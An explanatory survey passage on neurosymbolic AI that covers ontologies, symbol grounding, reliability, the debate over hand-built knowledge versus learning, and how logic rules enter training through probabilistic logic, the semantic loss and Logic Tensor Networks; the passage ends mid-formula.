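# Ontologies and symbolic rules in learning agents: grounding, interpretability and reliability

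## Ontologies, learned components and the problem of grounding

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and logical rules. A neural network consists of numerical weights that are adjusted by training on examples. It can label a camera image, but its weights contain no explicit reasons for that label. In a symbolic system, people write categories and rules, and a program uses logic to derive conclusions from them. Mättas, Järv and Tammet (2026), in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, trace the symbolic tradition to programs such as ELIZA (1966) and the neural tradition to the perceptron (1958), and date early attempts to combine them to the late 1980s and the 1990s.

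In a typical design, a neural network converts sensor data into symbols, and a reasoning program applies rules to them. Advocates expect such hybrids to be easier to interpret and more reliable than networks alone. Both benefits depend on the network assigning symbols correctly. For example, a rule about pedestrians protects them only if the network outputs the symbol "pedestrian" when one is present.

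### A five-line ontology

The symbolic half is often an ontology, an explicit, machine-readable statement of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and relations, and the axioms they obey. A toy ontology for road scenes needs five lines, but real ones are large. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) presents an ontology of urban traffic that fills 26 files.

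| Part | Statement | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Pedestrian ⊑ RoadUser; Car ⊑ RoadUser; RedLight ⊑ TrafficLight; GreenLight ⊑ TrafficLight | Pedestrians and cars are road users; red and green lights are traffic lights |
| Disjointness axiom | RedLight ⊓ GreenLight ⊑ ⊥ | Nothing is both a red light and a green light |
| Relation | inPathOf(RoadUser, Car) | A road user can be in the path of a car |
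| Rule | Pedestrian(x) ∧ inPathOf(x, y) → MustStop(y) | If a pedestrian is in the path of a car, that car must stop |
| Fact | Pedestrian(p1) | The individual p1 is a pedestrian |

Symbols such as Pedestrian and inPathOf are predicates, which are true or false of one or more objects. The categories and the relation make up the schema, the part of the ontology that determines what a system can represent. This schema cannot express any statement about ice on the road or a broken traffic light.

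The disjointness axiom has a close counterpart in practice. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) lists road-scene requirements that a single detected object cannot be more than one of red, amber and green, and that an object with one of those colours cannot also be a pedestrian, a car or a bus. If the colour requirement applied to whole images instead of single detections, it would rule out many ordinary junctions, because one photograph can easily show a red light for the left lane and a green light for the right.

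The first four lines apply to every scene, and the last concerns one individual. Specialists in description logic, the family of formal languages behind most ontologies, call the general axioms the T-Box and the particular facts the A-Box. People write the T-Box in advance, while the A-Box comes from each scene. Westhofen and colleagues converted drone recordings of city traffic into A-Box facts and used a reasoner to search them for risk factors. Some of the questions they wanted their ontology to answer need only the T-Box, such as whether a foggy night and sun glare can occur together. Others need both parts, such as whether this pedestrian is hidden from view, or whether a perceived pedestrian moving at 40 km/h is consistent with the axioms. An inconsistency there is a useful warning, but logic alone cannot determine whether the sensors or the axioms are at fault.

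Nothing in the table places p1 in the path of any car. Suppose the scene also contains a car, car1. What a reasoner concludes from the missing fact depends on the convention it uses. Under the closed-world assumption, common in databases, a statement that the reasoner cannot derive counts as false, so p1 is not in the path of car1 and the car may drive on. Under the open-world assumption, which is usual for ontologies, the statement stays undecided. If O ⊨ α means that the ontology O entails the statement α, then O ⊭ α does not by itself imply O ⊨ ¬α.

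Westhofen and colleagues describe a person in a carnival costume whom the perception system fails to detect. The A-Box then contains no road user, but an open-world reasoner does not infer that the road is empty. This is cautious, but a car that moves only once it has proof of an empty road needs a component that asserts absences, and that component can be wrong too.

### Harnad's problem

A reasoner processes the five lines using only the form of the symbols. Every derivation would still go through if Pedestrian were renamed K7 and inPathOf were renamed R2 throughout, because the English words only help the human reader.

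In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens that explicit rules combine based only on their shape, and that people can systematically interpret as having meaning. He argued that this interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The symbol grounding problem is how the interpretation could instead belong to the system itself.

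Harnad illustrates the problem with a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from the dictionary alone would find unknown strings defined only by other unknown strings. The task is hard but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists do something similar with dead languages by drawing on a language and a world they already know. Someone learning Chinese as a first language has no such knowledge and would go from string to string without ever reaching a meaning, which Harnad calls the merry-go-round. A purely symbolic program is closer to this second learner. More text does not help, because further definitions are only more symbols. A longer T-Box does not help either, because it connects the symbols more tightly to one another but not to anything outside them.

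Harnad argued that finding the right way to connect symbols to the world is nearly the whole problem of cognition. He was responding to the standard reply in 1990, that one need only connect them in the right way. He sketched a hybrid solution in which sensory input leaves analogue copies and a neural network learns to pick out the features in them that reliably distinguish horses from everything else. The name "horse" attaches to the network's output, and "stripes" is grounded in the same way. "Zebra" can then be defined as "horse" and "stripes" and inherits their grounding, so a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight.

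Harnad's network learns from images paired with feedback about their names. Many current hybrids learn without this feedback. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that developers usually train them only on final answers, because labels for the individual symbols are expensive. Whoever wrote the rules has already chosen the names, and the network may attach them to the wrong things while still giving right answers.

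Harnad wrote in a footnote that grounding is, strictly, a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general, though he expected that machine vision and robotics might gain from solving it. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980, on which Harnad drew, sets a harder standard. A man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook, and Searle concludes that neither he nor any computer doing the same understands the language. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) points out that, on Searle's view, the whole room would still not understand Chinese even with cameras and microphones. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) adds that Searle's criticism also covers neural networks, whereas Harnad aimed only at symbolic AI and was hopeful about a solution.

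In hybrid systems, grounding is the link between a symbol and the things in the world, or the patterns in sensor data, that it is meant to stand for. For a car on a public road, it is enough that the symbol "pedestrian" is true of inputs that show a pedestrian and false of all others. This is a weaker requirement than understanding, and we can test it without settling whether the car understands the symbol.

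"Grounding" has other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. In *Grounding From an AI and Cognitive Science Lens*, Bajaj, Shalin and colleagues (2024) found that AI researchers typically use it to mean connecting concepts to a knowledge base or world model, and they complain that the field has no consistent definition. In work on language models, it often just means that the model retrieves or cites a document, so a model that is grounded in this sense can cite the highway code accurately without being able to recognise a pedestrian.

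### What makes a system hybrid

Rule-like behaviour does not by itself make a system hybrid. A purely learned driving network may brake at every red light, and so act in accordance with the rule "stop at red", although no part of it represents that rule. Harnad made the same point about a thermostat, which one can describe as following a rule about 70 degrees although the device contains no such rule.

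Mättas and colleagues use a stricter, two-part criterion. The system must contain an explicit symbolic representation with defined operators, such as logical rules, an executable program, or a knowledge graph (a network of stored facts) with a query engine. These operators must also constrain, check or otherwise take part in training or inference. Retrieval, tool use and chains of reasoning in ordinary language do not meet the criterion by themselves.

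A language model that answers questions about traffic law is part of a hybrid system if it writes a formal query and a reasoner runs that query against an ontology. The reasoner will reject a malformed query, but it will run a well-formed query that misstates the question and return a wrong answer without warning. Adding a verifier that accepts or rejects outputs also makes the system a hybrid, though the verifier guarantees only the property it checks, under the assumptions its designers state. A system in which the model just looks up a passage and then answers in prose is not a hybrid, because nothing certifies the answer, even though the passage may reduce factual errors.

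The criterion is broad enough to include a network that developers trained with a penalty for breaking rules but that uses no rules when it runs. A system labelled "hybrid" may therefore have nothing checking its outputs once it is in use.

### The driving example

Much of the research on hybrids that classify images uses the same small example, which Marconato and colleagues simplify from BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images labelled with permitted driving actions. The car detects pedestrians, red lights and green lights, and it must stop if a pedestrian or a red light is present.

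Each of the three is a concept, a symbol that stands for a property of the input and takes a value for each image. (Description logicians use "concept" for what the table above calls a category.) A neural network, the concept extractor, maps the image to concept values. A reasoning layer then derives the answer from those values and the rule

(pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇔ stop.

In their worked example, the extractor gives an image a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light, and treats the three as independent. A probabilistic reasoning layer adds up the probabilities of all combinations that require a stop. A red light without a pedestrian contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, both together 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and a pedestrian without a red light 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The total is 0.92, so the car stops. The green light's probability does not affect the result because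 the green light is not part of the rule.

The double arrow requires the car to stop when a pedestrian or red light is present, and it also lets the car go whenever both concepts are false. A missed pedestrian thus has the same effect as a missing fact under the closed-world reading. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier version with a one-way arrow, which requires a stop in the same situations but places no constraint on the car in others. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) gives fuller rules for the same task. The car may drive forward if there is a green light, a clear road or traffic ahead to follow. It must stop if there is a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle, and it cannot go forward when it stops.

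### What "reliable" and "interpretable" can mean

Suppose the extractor misses a pedestrian on a dark road with no traffic light and sets all three concepts to false. The reasoning layer then outputs "go", which is wrong but follows the rule exactly. Accuracy is agreement with the correct answer, while validity is agreement with the given rules, whether or not the symbols are correctly grounded. The two can differ even more under the one-way rule, because a car that never moves always satisfies it, even when the correct answer is "go".

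Validity and accuracy also respond differently to distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. For example, a car trained only on images of dry summer streets may later have to drive in snow. A reasoning layer that strictly enforces the rule will still produce valid outputs, because it applies the rule to the network's concept values whether or not they are correct. Accuracy depends on whether the extractor still recognises a pedestrian in a white coat. A claim that hybrids stay reliable in new conditions could mean that their outputs remain valid or that they remain accurate, but validity alone does not protect the pedestrian.

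If a system is calibrated, about 92 per cent of the images to which it gives a stop probability near 0.92 call for a stop. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration by sorting cases into bins by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. A well-calibrated system's confidence can still be unhelpful. A system that reports 0.9 every time and is right nine times in ten has no gap, but its confidence doesn't help the user tell which cases it got wrong.

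Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to define reliability in four categories: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limited harm when failure occurs. Their definition excludes raw accuracy. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They tested AI agents in general and did not compare hybrids with purely learned systems, so the result is not evidence for or against rules. It does show why an accuracy score cannot replace the other measurements. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) presents similar categories as questions and includes schema changes among the disturbances that a robust system should withstand.

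"Interpretable" also has two meanings, readable and faithful. An explanation is readable if a person can follow its symbols and steps, as in "red light is true, therefore stop". It is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the output. Mättas and colleagues stress this difference because a coherent explanation can sound right to a reader and have little to do with how the model reached its decision. For example, if the stopping rule was used only as a penalty during a network's training, developers can still print the rule beside each decision. The printout is readable, but the network does not evaluate the rule when it runs.

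A reasoning layer improves the situation, but only for the last step. The layer does derive "stop" from the value of "red light", so a log of that derivation is faithful. But the log doesn't show how the network's weights produced the value of 0.9 for "red light". In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues describe a car that stops for a pedestrian, but whose explanation gives a red light as the reason. The rule in the explanation did produce the stop, but a passenger who reads it would wrongly believe there was a red light.

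## The case for combining explicit knowledge with learning, and the case against

Advocates give several reasons for adding an ontology and rules to a learned system, some of which have held up better over time than others. Two of the most persistent advocates are the computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Opponents reply that hand-built knowledge takes a lot of work to build and that larger learned models eventually outperform systems that rely on it.

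### Rules that hold every time

One argument for combining the two is that some outputs are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and training can only make them rarer. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, explain that a training penalty lets a network trade a rule off against other goals and guarantees nothing about future inputs. They conclude that wherever a rule must always hold, a system needs a separate, explicit layer that checks every output and rejects or repairs any that break the rule. In protein design, for example, a molecule may have to satisfy constraints on its charge, its amino-acid counts and particular positions all at once, which a network alone struggles to do reliably.

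d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, adds a point about long chains of reasoning. A network that feeds each result into its next step accumulates small errors, whereas the rules A → B, B → C and C → D work equally well in a chain of any length. Suppose a network gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. It will then get all of 100 steps right only about 37 per cent of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

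Exact rules avoid this loss, but few rules about everyday life are exact. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) use the rule "people love their children", which is true only by default, and they acknowledge that a long chain of such rules can end in an error. Such rules therefore become less reliable over a long chain, as the network does. The advantage that d'Avila Garcez describes is real in arithmetic or a well-drafted traffic code, but much smaller in common-sense reasoning.

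Evidence that most accidents came from misread scenes rather than broken rules would count against the argument, because enforcing rules does not protect a pedestrian whom the concept extractor missed. Enforcing an incorrect or overly strict constraint may also make the outputs worse, as Marra and colleagues warn.

### Saving data and reusing knowledge

A person can write in one line a rule that a network would need many examples to infer. A rule supplied in advance also excludes every hypothesis that conflicts with it. For example, a driving network given the rule to stop for pedestrians and red lights still has to learn what they look like, but not that it should stop for them. D'Avila Garcez therefore concludes that hybrids should need less data and smaller networks. Marra and colleagues are more cautious and call this a research hypothesis.

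The argument would be much weaker if developers could skip task-specific training and do just as well. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) tested this on five benchmarks in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. They compared hybrids in which a network was trained to supply symbols to a reasoning program with hybrids in which a general-purpose model supplied the symbols from a prompt alone.

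| Task | Better version | Lead in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits | Trained | 11 |
| Evaluating handwritten arithmetic | Trained | 25 |
| Naming a plant from a leaf | Trained | 31 |
| Working out family relationships from text | Prompted | 39 |
| Answering questions about pictures of simple objects | Prompted | 15 |

The trained version's advantage shrank as the prompted models grew, and the models in this test, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. The result weakens the claim that rules are valuable because they save training data, since developers can now often start from a pretrained model. It is not evidence against rules themselves, because both versions used a program. Stein and colleagues accept exceptions for specialised domains with little pretraining data and for settings with too little computing power for a large model.

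A related argument concerns reuse in new tasks. d'Avila Garcez's example is the rule

∀X,Y,Z (GreaterThan(X,Y) ∧ GreaterThan(Y,Z) → GreaterThan(X,Z)).

A system might learn this rule from pictures of block towers and then apply it to handwritten digits, where nothing in the images shows that 7 is greater than 3. The rule does not mention blocks or digits, and it covers any number of objects. He concludes that symbolic knowledge can carry over to new domains and cases far outside the training data. Marcus cites a similar robot experiment in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved an unseen four-block version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in 78 per cent of attempts, while two purely learned robot models failed.

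A system that extrapolates from rules applies a mistaken rule just as widely as a correct one. If it transferred the GreaterThan rule from towers to football results, it would conclude that a team that beat the league leaders must also beat every team the leaders have beaten.

Reusing a symbol also fails if it meant something unintended in the first task. Marra and colleagues discuss a network that represents pedestrians as red lights. An ordinary car still behaves correctly because it must stop for both, but an emergency vehicle that is allowed to cross red lights would not stop for pedestrians. Researchers have already observed this kind of failure in trained hybrids, so the argument for reuse holds only for symbols whose grounding someone has checked.

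### Tracing and correcting a decision

Lenat and Marcus want a trustworthy system to answer "why?" repeatedly until it reaches basic facts, and to give the source of each fact along the way. In their example, a system must work out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. A logic program can assume that the person is not smiling and derive a contradiction from a few rules: a daughter is one's child, people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, the accomplishments of loved ones make people happy, and happy people smile. The derivation then serves as the explanation for the answer. The argument for hybrids is that important decisions need reasons people can inspect, and that an explicit derivation records every fact and rule it used, so a person can find a faulty one and change it.

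The record can also help developers trace errors to perception. In one of Stein and colleagues' examples, a hybrid was asked what a green cylinder was made of and wrongly answered "rubber". The intermediate symbols showed that the model had misread the metal cylinder as rubber, so a developer would know that the program was not at fault.

d'Avila Garcez wants to extend this benefit to networks that have no reasoning layer, by extracting rules from their weights. Given an extracted rule A → B, an expert could ask what is the smallest change to A that would push the probability of B below 0.5. The answer describes the network only as well as the extracted rule matches it, a property he calls fidelity. He also concedes that extraction is the main bottleneck of his programme, and for large language models "a daunting task, if not impossible".

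It would count against the whole argument if an experiment found that people with access to derivations caught and fixed no more errors than people without them. Traceability would then have little practical value, even if the record was faithful.

### Stating what is safe

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make a case for explicit symbols that doesn't depend on better performance. They propose that a powerful AI system should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

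They argue first that testing cannot give high assurance, because testers may miss a failure and conditions in use differ from those in the test. They then argue that safety concerns outcomes. Without a world model, a verifier can only establish facts about a system's inputs and outputs, such as "the controller sends a brake signal when this pixel pattern appears". The verifier needs a formal description of people, cars and collisions to establish that no one gets hurt. They conclude that strong assurance needs a vocabulary for stating what is safe, and an ontology is one way to supply it.

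They grade ways of writing the specification from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every context. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula whose basic terms are neural networks that link human concepts to physical states. It has the same structure and the same weakness as the stopping rule with its concept extractor. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2025 statement that lists guaranteed safety by design among its research directions, illustrates the difficulty with the example of a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but not one to recognise their own mother.

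Critics accept the proposal's logic but doubt its world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets, and that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to get data on the starting conditions accurate enough to derive strong guarantees.

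Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection and gave three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly as steps are added. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it is about 37 per cent after a thousand steps. The second reply is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. That may be so, but such a model could consist of network weights that nobody can read, and they concede that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or interpretability. The third and most convincing reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can examine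 them.

The argument would be weaker if systems with valid certificates still caused harm through something their world models omitted, or if testing alone produced a safety record like aviation's.

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice has already narrowed its aims. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, and in May 2026 its director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan. The agency had cancelled an £18 million strand on machine learning, because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, and put the money into tools for formal modelling. One goal is a "meta-ontology", a common language in which engineers could express models as different as electronic circuits and epidemics. ARIA also moved its first applications towards cybersecurity, which the plan describes as urgent and unusually promising. Grounding is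 also easier there, because a computer program is already a formal object and does not have to be recognised from camera images.

### Sutton's argument from computation

The best-known argument against built-in knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton observes that researchers have often built their own knowledge into AI systems, which helped in the short term, but that progress eventually levelled off and the breakthrough came from an opposing approach that used more computation for search and learning. This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while human knowledge of a domain does not grow at the same rate.

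Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go programs followed the same pattern twenty years later, but also learned from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that developers should build in only general methods for finding structure, not the structure people have already found. He later told the journal *Nature*, in remarks that *Scientific American* carried, that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element to today's AI "is probably a mistake".

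These examples leave room for some explicit rules. The designers of the chess and Go programs wrote down which moves were legal and what counted as winning, and left the programs to find good play. Sutton's argument applies to advice on how to do a task well, which a learner with enough computation can discover for itself, but it applies less to a statement of what people require. With more computation, a car may learn to recognise pedestrians in the dark, but the duty to stop for them comes from the law, and a regulator may want it in a form that someone can check. His argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that rules save data than against the claims about validity and safety.

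Sutton's argument would be weaker if explicit programs kept their lead in some domain as learned models grew. Stein and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed accurate on harder family-relationship puzzles when it passed its symbols to a program, but was less accurate when it reasoned in words. Their comparison covers only one model, from 2025, so it can't show whether programs would keep that lead as models grow.

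### What Cyc cost

The most ambitious test of hand-built knowledge is Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Such facts rarely appear in textbooks because readers already know them.

Lenat and Marcus report that by 2023 the work had taken four decades and 2,000 person-years and had produced tens of millions of hand-written assertions. In 1986 Lenat had expected to need at least 250,000 rules. Staff checked each axiom by hand for correctness, generality and the contexts in which it applied. Larger teams generally got less done in total, because their work became less coherent.

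Reasoning over all this knowledge took further work. Cyc's language can express a sentence such as "Putin wants the U.S. to be worried", but general theorem proving in such an expressive language is extremely slow. The team therefore wrote special-purpose reasoners, such as one for quadratic equations and another for balancing chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat says in a footnote that the general theorem prover had timed out on over a million queries in a row, and that the team quietly turned it off about ten years earlier.

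Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review (2016) describes how it spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other. But its reception outside the company that built it was lukewarm. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be because the system was closed. That secrecy also makes it hard to tell how much of the disappointing result is due to the approach and how much to the way one company pursued it.

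Cyc is good evidence that writing broad knowledge by hand takes a lot of labor. It is weaker evidence against a hybrid with a few dozen traffic rules, where the domain is narrow and a network handles perception. Writing axioms is also becoming less laborious. Ammann's plan relies on AI agents to draft formal models and proofs in large numbers while people audit the specifications and assumptions. But Cyc's staff spent much of their effort on this kind of checking, so faster drafting may mainly give human auditors more to check.

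### Which failures of learned models remain

Much of the case for hybrids has relied on listing what learned models could not do. Lenat and Marcus reported in 2023 that ChatGPT could state that Romeo commits suicide but answered that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. It also invented a journal article, and its answers on whether a number was prime changed from one month to the next. At the end of 2025, d'Avila Garcez wrote that language models failed when the names in a problem changed, made mistakes in multi-step problems, adapted poorly to novelty and still invented facts. He concluded that the "scale is all you need" approach had failed. Belle and Marcus also cite persistent difficulties with reliable symbolic reasoning in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026).

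Poor adaptation to novelty by learned models is no longer a good reason for hybrids. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

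Long chains of reasoning are also no longer a general obstacle. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The multi-step puzzles that earlier critics relied on are no longer difficult for a model that does research mathematics.

Networks still make confident errors. OpenAI withdrew three of those manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Rabanser and colleagues also found that reliability had improved much less than capability. Advocates can no longer argue that networks are unable to reason, but they can still argue that a user often cannot tell a network's good reasoning from its bad reasoning without an independent check.

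In a post in May, Marcus (2026) called the laboratories' use of harnesses (the software around a model that runs its tools and manages its work) and neurosymbolic tools "absolute vindication" of his position. The 30-point gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups shows that the surrounding software matters. It vindicates hybrids only if that software meets the criterion of Mättas and colleagues, and a harness that merely stores a model's notes does not meet it.

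### Proofs that a program checks

Combining a learned model with a symbolic checker has succeeded most clearly in mathematics. The model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If a step fails, the checker rejects the proof and the model can try again. About 45 per cent of OpenAI's October papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

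Advocates of hybrids can cite this work as support because the checker is an explicit symbolic component that decides which proofs to accept. Marra and colleagues name Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and agents that use Lean as prominent examples of combining the two approaches, and d'Avila Garcez counts a language model with a proof assistant as a hybrid. Sutton's supporters can also cite it, because the model learned how to find proofs from data and computation rather than from a hand-written theory of how mathematicians do it, and the checker's small set of logical rules resembles the rules of chess. More than half of the papers came without any checkable code, which suggests that the model can often find an argument without a formal check on its final answer. Symbolic tools may still have helped during training, when developers also use proof checkers to supply feedback, as Marra and colleagues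 note.

The two camps agree about what happened but disagree about which part deserves the credit. The learned model makes the discoveries and the checker verifies them. This fits the argument from validity well, but gives little support to the claim that hand-built knowledge makes systems more capable.

Formal proof also avoids Harnad's symbol grounding problem. A Lean definition of "prime number" specifies everything about primes that the proof needs. If someone renamed the symbol to K7 throughout, the theorem would still be true of the same numbers. The proof doesn't require identifying primes from sensor data, so it can't go wrong because a concept extractor misclassified something.

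A formal statement can still differ from what the mathematician meant. If a definition of "prime" accidentally included 1, the checker could certify a theorem about the wrong set of numbers. Ammann acknowledges this by describing stored theorems as true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms" and asking people to audit the specifications. In mathematics that audit is often manageable, because the definitions and the statement can be far shorter than the proof.

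An audit of a self-driving car would have to cover the camera as well as the rules, because a Lean proof that the car brakes whenever Pedestrian(x) and inPathOf(x, y) are true does not show that the network detects the pedestrian.

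## How logical rules are built into a neural network

The car in the driving example has to learn what pedestrians and red lights look like, usually from images labeled only with the correct action, "stop" or "go". Networks learn by gradient descent. A program measures the error on each answer as a number, called the loss, calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A logical rule is either satisfied or broken, so it has no gradient to follow, and developers must first convert it into a form that can guide changes to the weights.

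A concept extractor turns an image x into concept probabilities, and a reasoning layer combines them with the rules K to give an answer y. Marconato and colleagues describe four well-studied ways to train such a system: probabilistic logic, the semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning. Their differences matter most when the extractor is uncertain, as it is for much of its training.

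### Probabilistic logic

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, started from ProbLog, a programming language in which each fact has a probability, and let neural networks supply some of those probabilities. The probability of an answer is a sum over concept assignments c, each of which sets every concept to true or false:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), over all c that entail y under the rules K.

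With the earlier probabilities of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, this gives P(stop) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. The calculation assumes that the two are independent, which can distort the system's confidence. Some rules also exclude certain assignments, such as labelling an object as both a red and a green light. The system gives those assignments zero probability and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.

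Training minimises −ln P(y | x) for the correct answer. The loss is −ln 0.92 ≈ 0.083 if the label is "stop" and −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53 if it is "go". To see what the extractor learns from each label, write r for the probability of a red light and p for that of a pedestrian:

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p).

A small increase in r raises P(stop) by 1 − p = 0.8 times that increase, while the same increase in p raises it by only 1 − r = 0.1 times that increase. A "stop" label therefore mainly reinforces "red light", which already has the higher probability. This helps if the light is red, but if the extractor has mistaken a pedestrian for a red light, it strengthens the mistake. A "go" label is more informative because it pushes both probabilities down.

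Manhaeve and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The program contained the definition of addition, and the network had to learn to recognise the digits. This combination learned faster and reached a higher score than a network that mapped both images directly to one of the 19 possible sums. After a small change to the program, a model trained on single digits could add three-digit numbers, though somewhat less accurately because errors in reading the digits compounded.

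### The semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, used the same kind of sum as a training penalty. For a logical constraint α and a network that gives concept i the probability pᵢ, the semantic loss is

L(α, p) = −ln Σ P(c), over all c that satisfy α,

where P(c) is the product of pᵢ for every concept that is true in c and 1 − pᵢ for every concept that is false. With the label "stop", the constraint is (pedestrian ∨ red light), and the loss is again −ln 0.92 ≈ 0.083.

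The number is the same as in DeepProbLog, but the rule has a different place in the system. Developers add the penalty to an ordinary loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + w × semantic loss.

The weight w determines how much a broken rule counts relative to other errors. In the driving example, the network would output both the concepts and the action, and the car would have no reasoning layer after training.

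Xu and colleagues showed that a penalty of this kind can help a network learn from unlabelled images. They gave a network 100 labelled handwritten digits, many unlabelled ones, and the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent. However, a simpler penalty on uncertain predictions, which used no logic, reached 96.3 per cent, so most of the gain probably came from pushing the network towards confident predictions. When every image had a label, the rule made almost no difference.

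### Logic Tensor Networks

*Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. Ordinary arithmetic then replaces the logical operators. The most common choice is product logic:

| Logical form | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a |
| A and B | ab |
| A or B | a + b − ab |
| if A then B | 1 − a + ab |

The training loss is 1 minus the average degree to which the examples satisfy the rules. For the driving example, "red light or pedestrian" scores 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, so the loss is 0.08.

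This agrees with the probability calculation, but the agreement depends on how someone writes the rule. Joining the clause to itself with "and" gives

(A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ B),

which means exactly the same as A ∨ B in ordinary logic. Product logic scores it at 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.846, and the loss nearly doubles to 0.154. A probability calculation still gives 0.92, because the second copy is true whenever the first is, whereas product logic multiplies the two as if they were separate events. An engineer who accidentally states a requirement twice therefore changes what the network learns. The semantic loss avoids this problem, since Xu and colleagues proved that it gives logically equivalent formulas the same value. They also tried two fuzzy versions of the "exactly one digit" rule for comparison. One always scored 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of it, so neither gave the network a useful signal.

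A rule about all cases needs a way of combining many degrees of truth. *Logic Tensor Networks* recommends

1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p),

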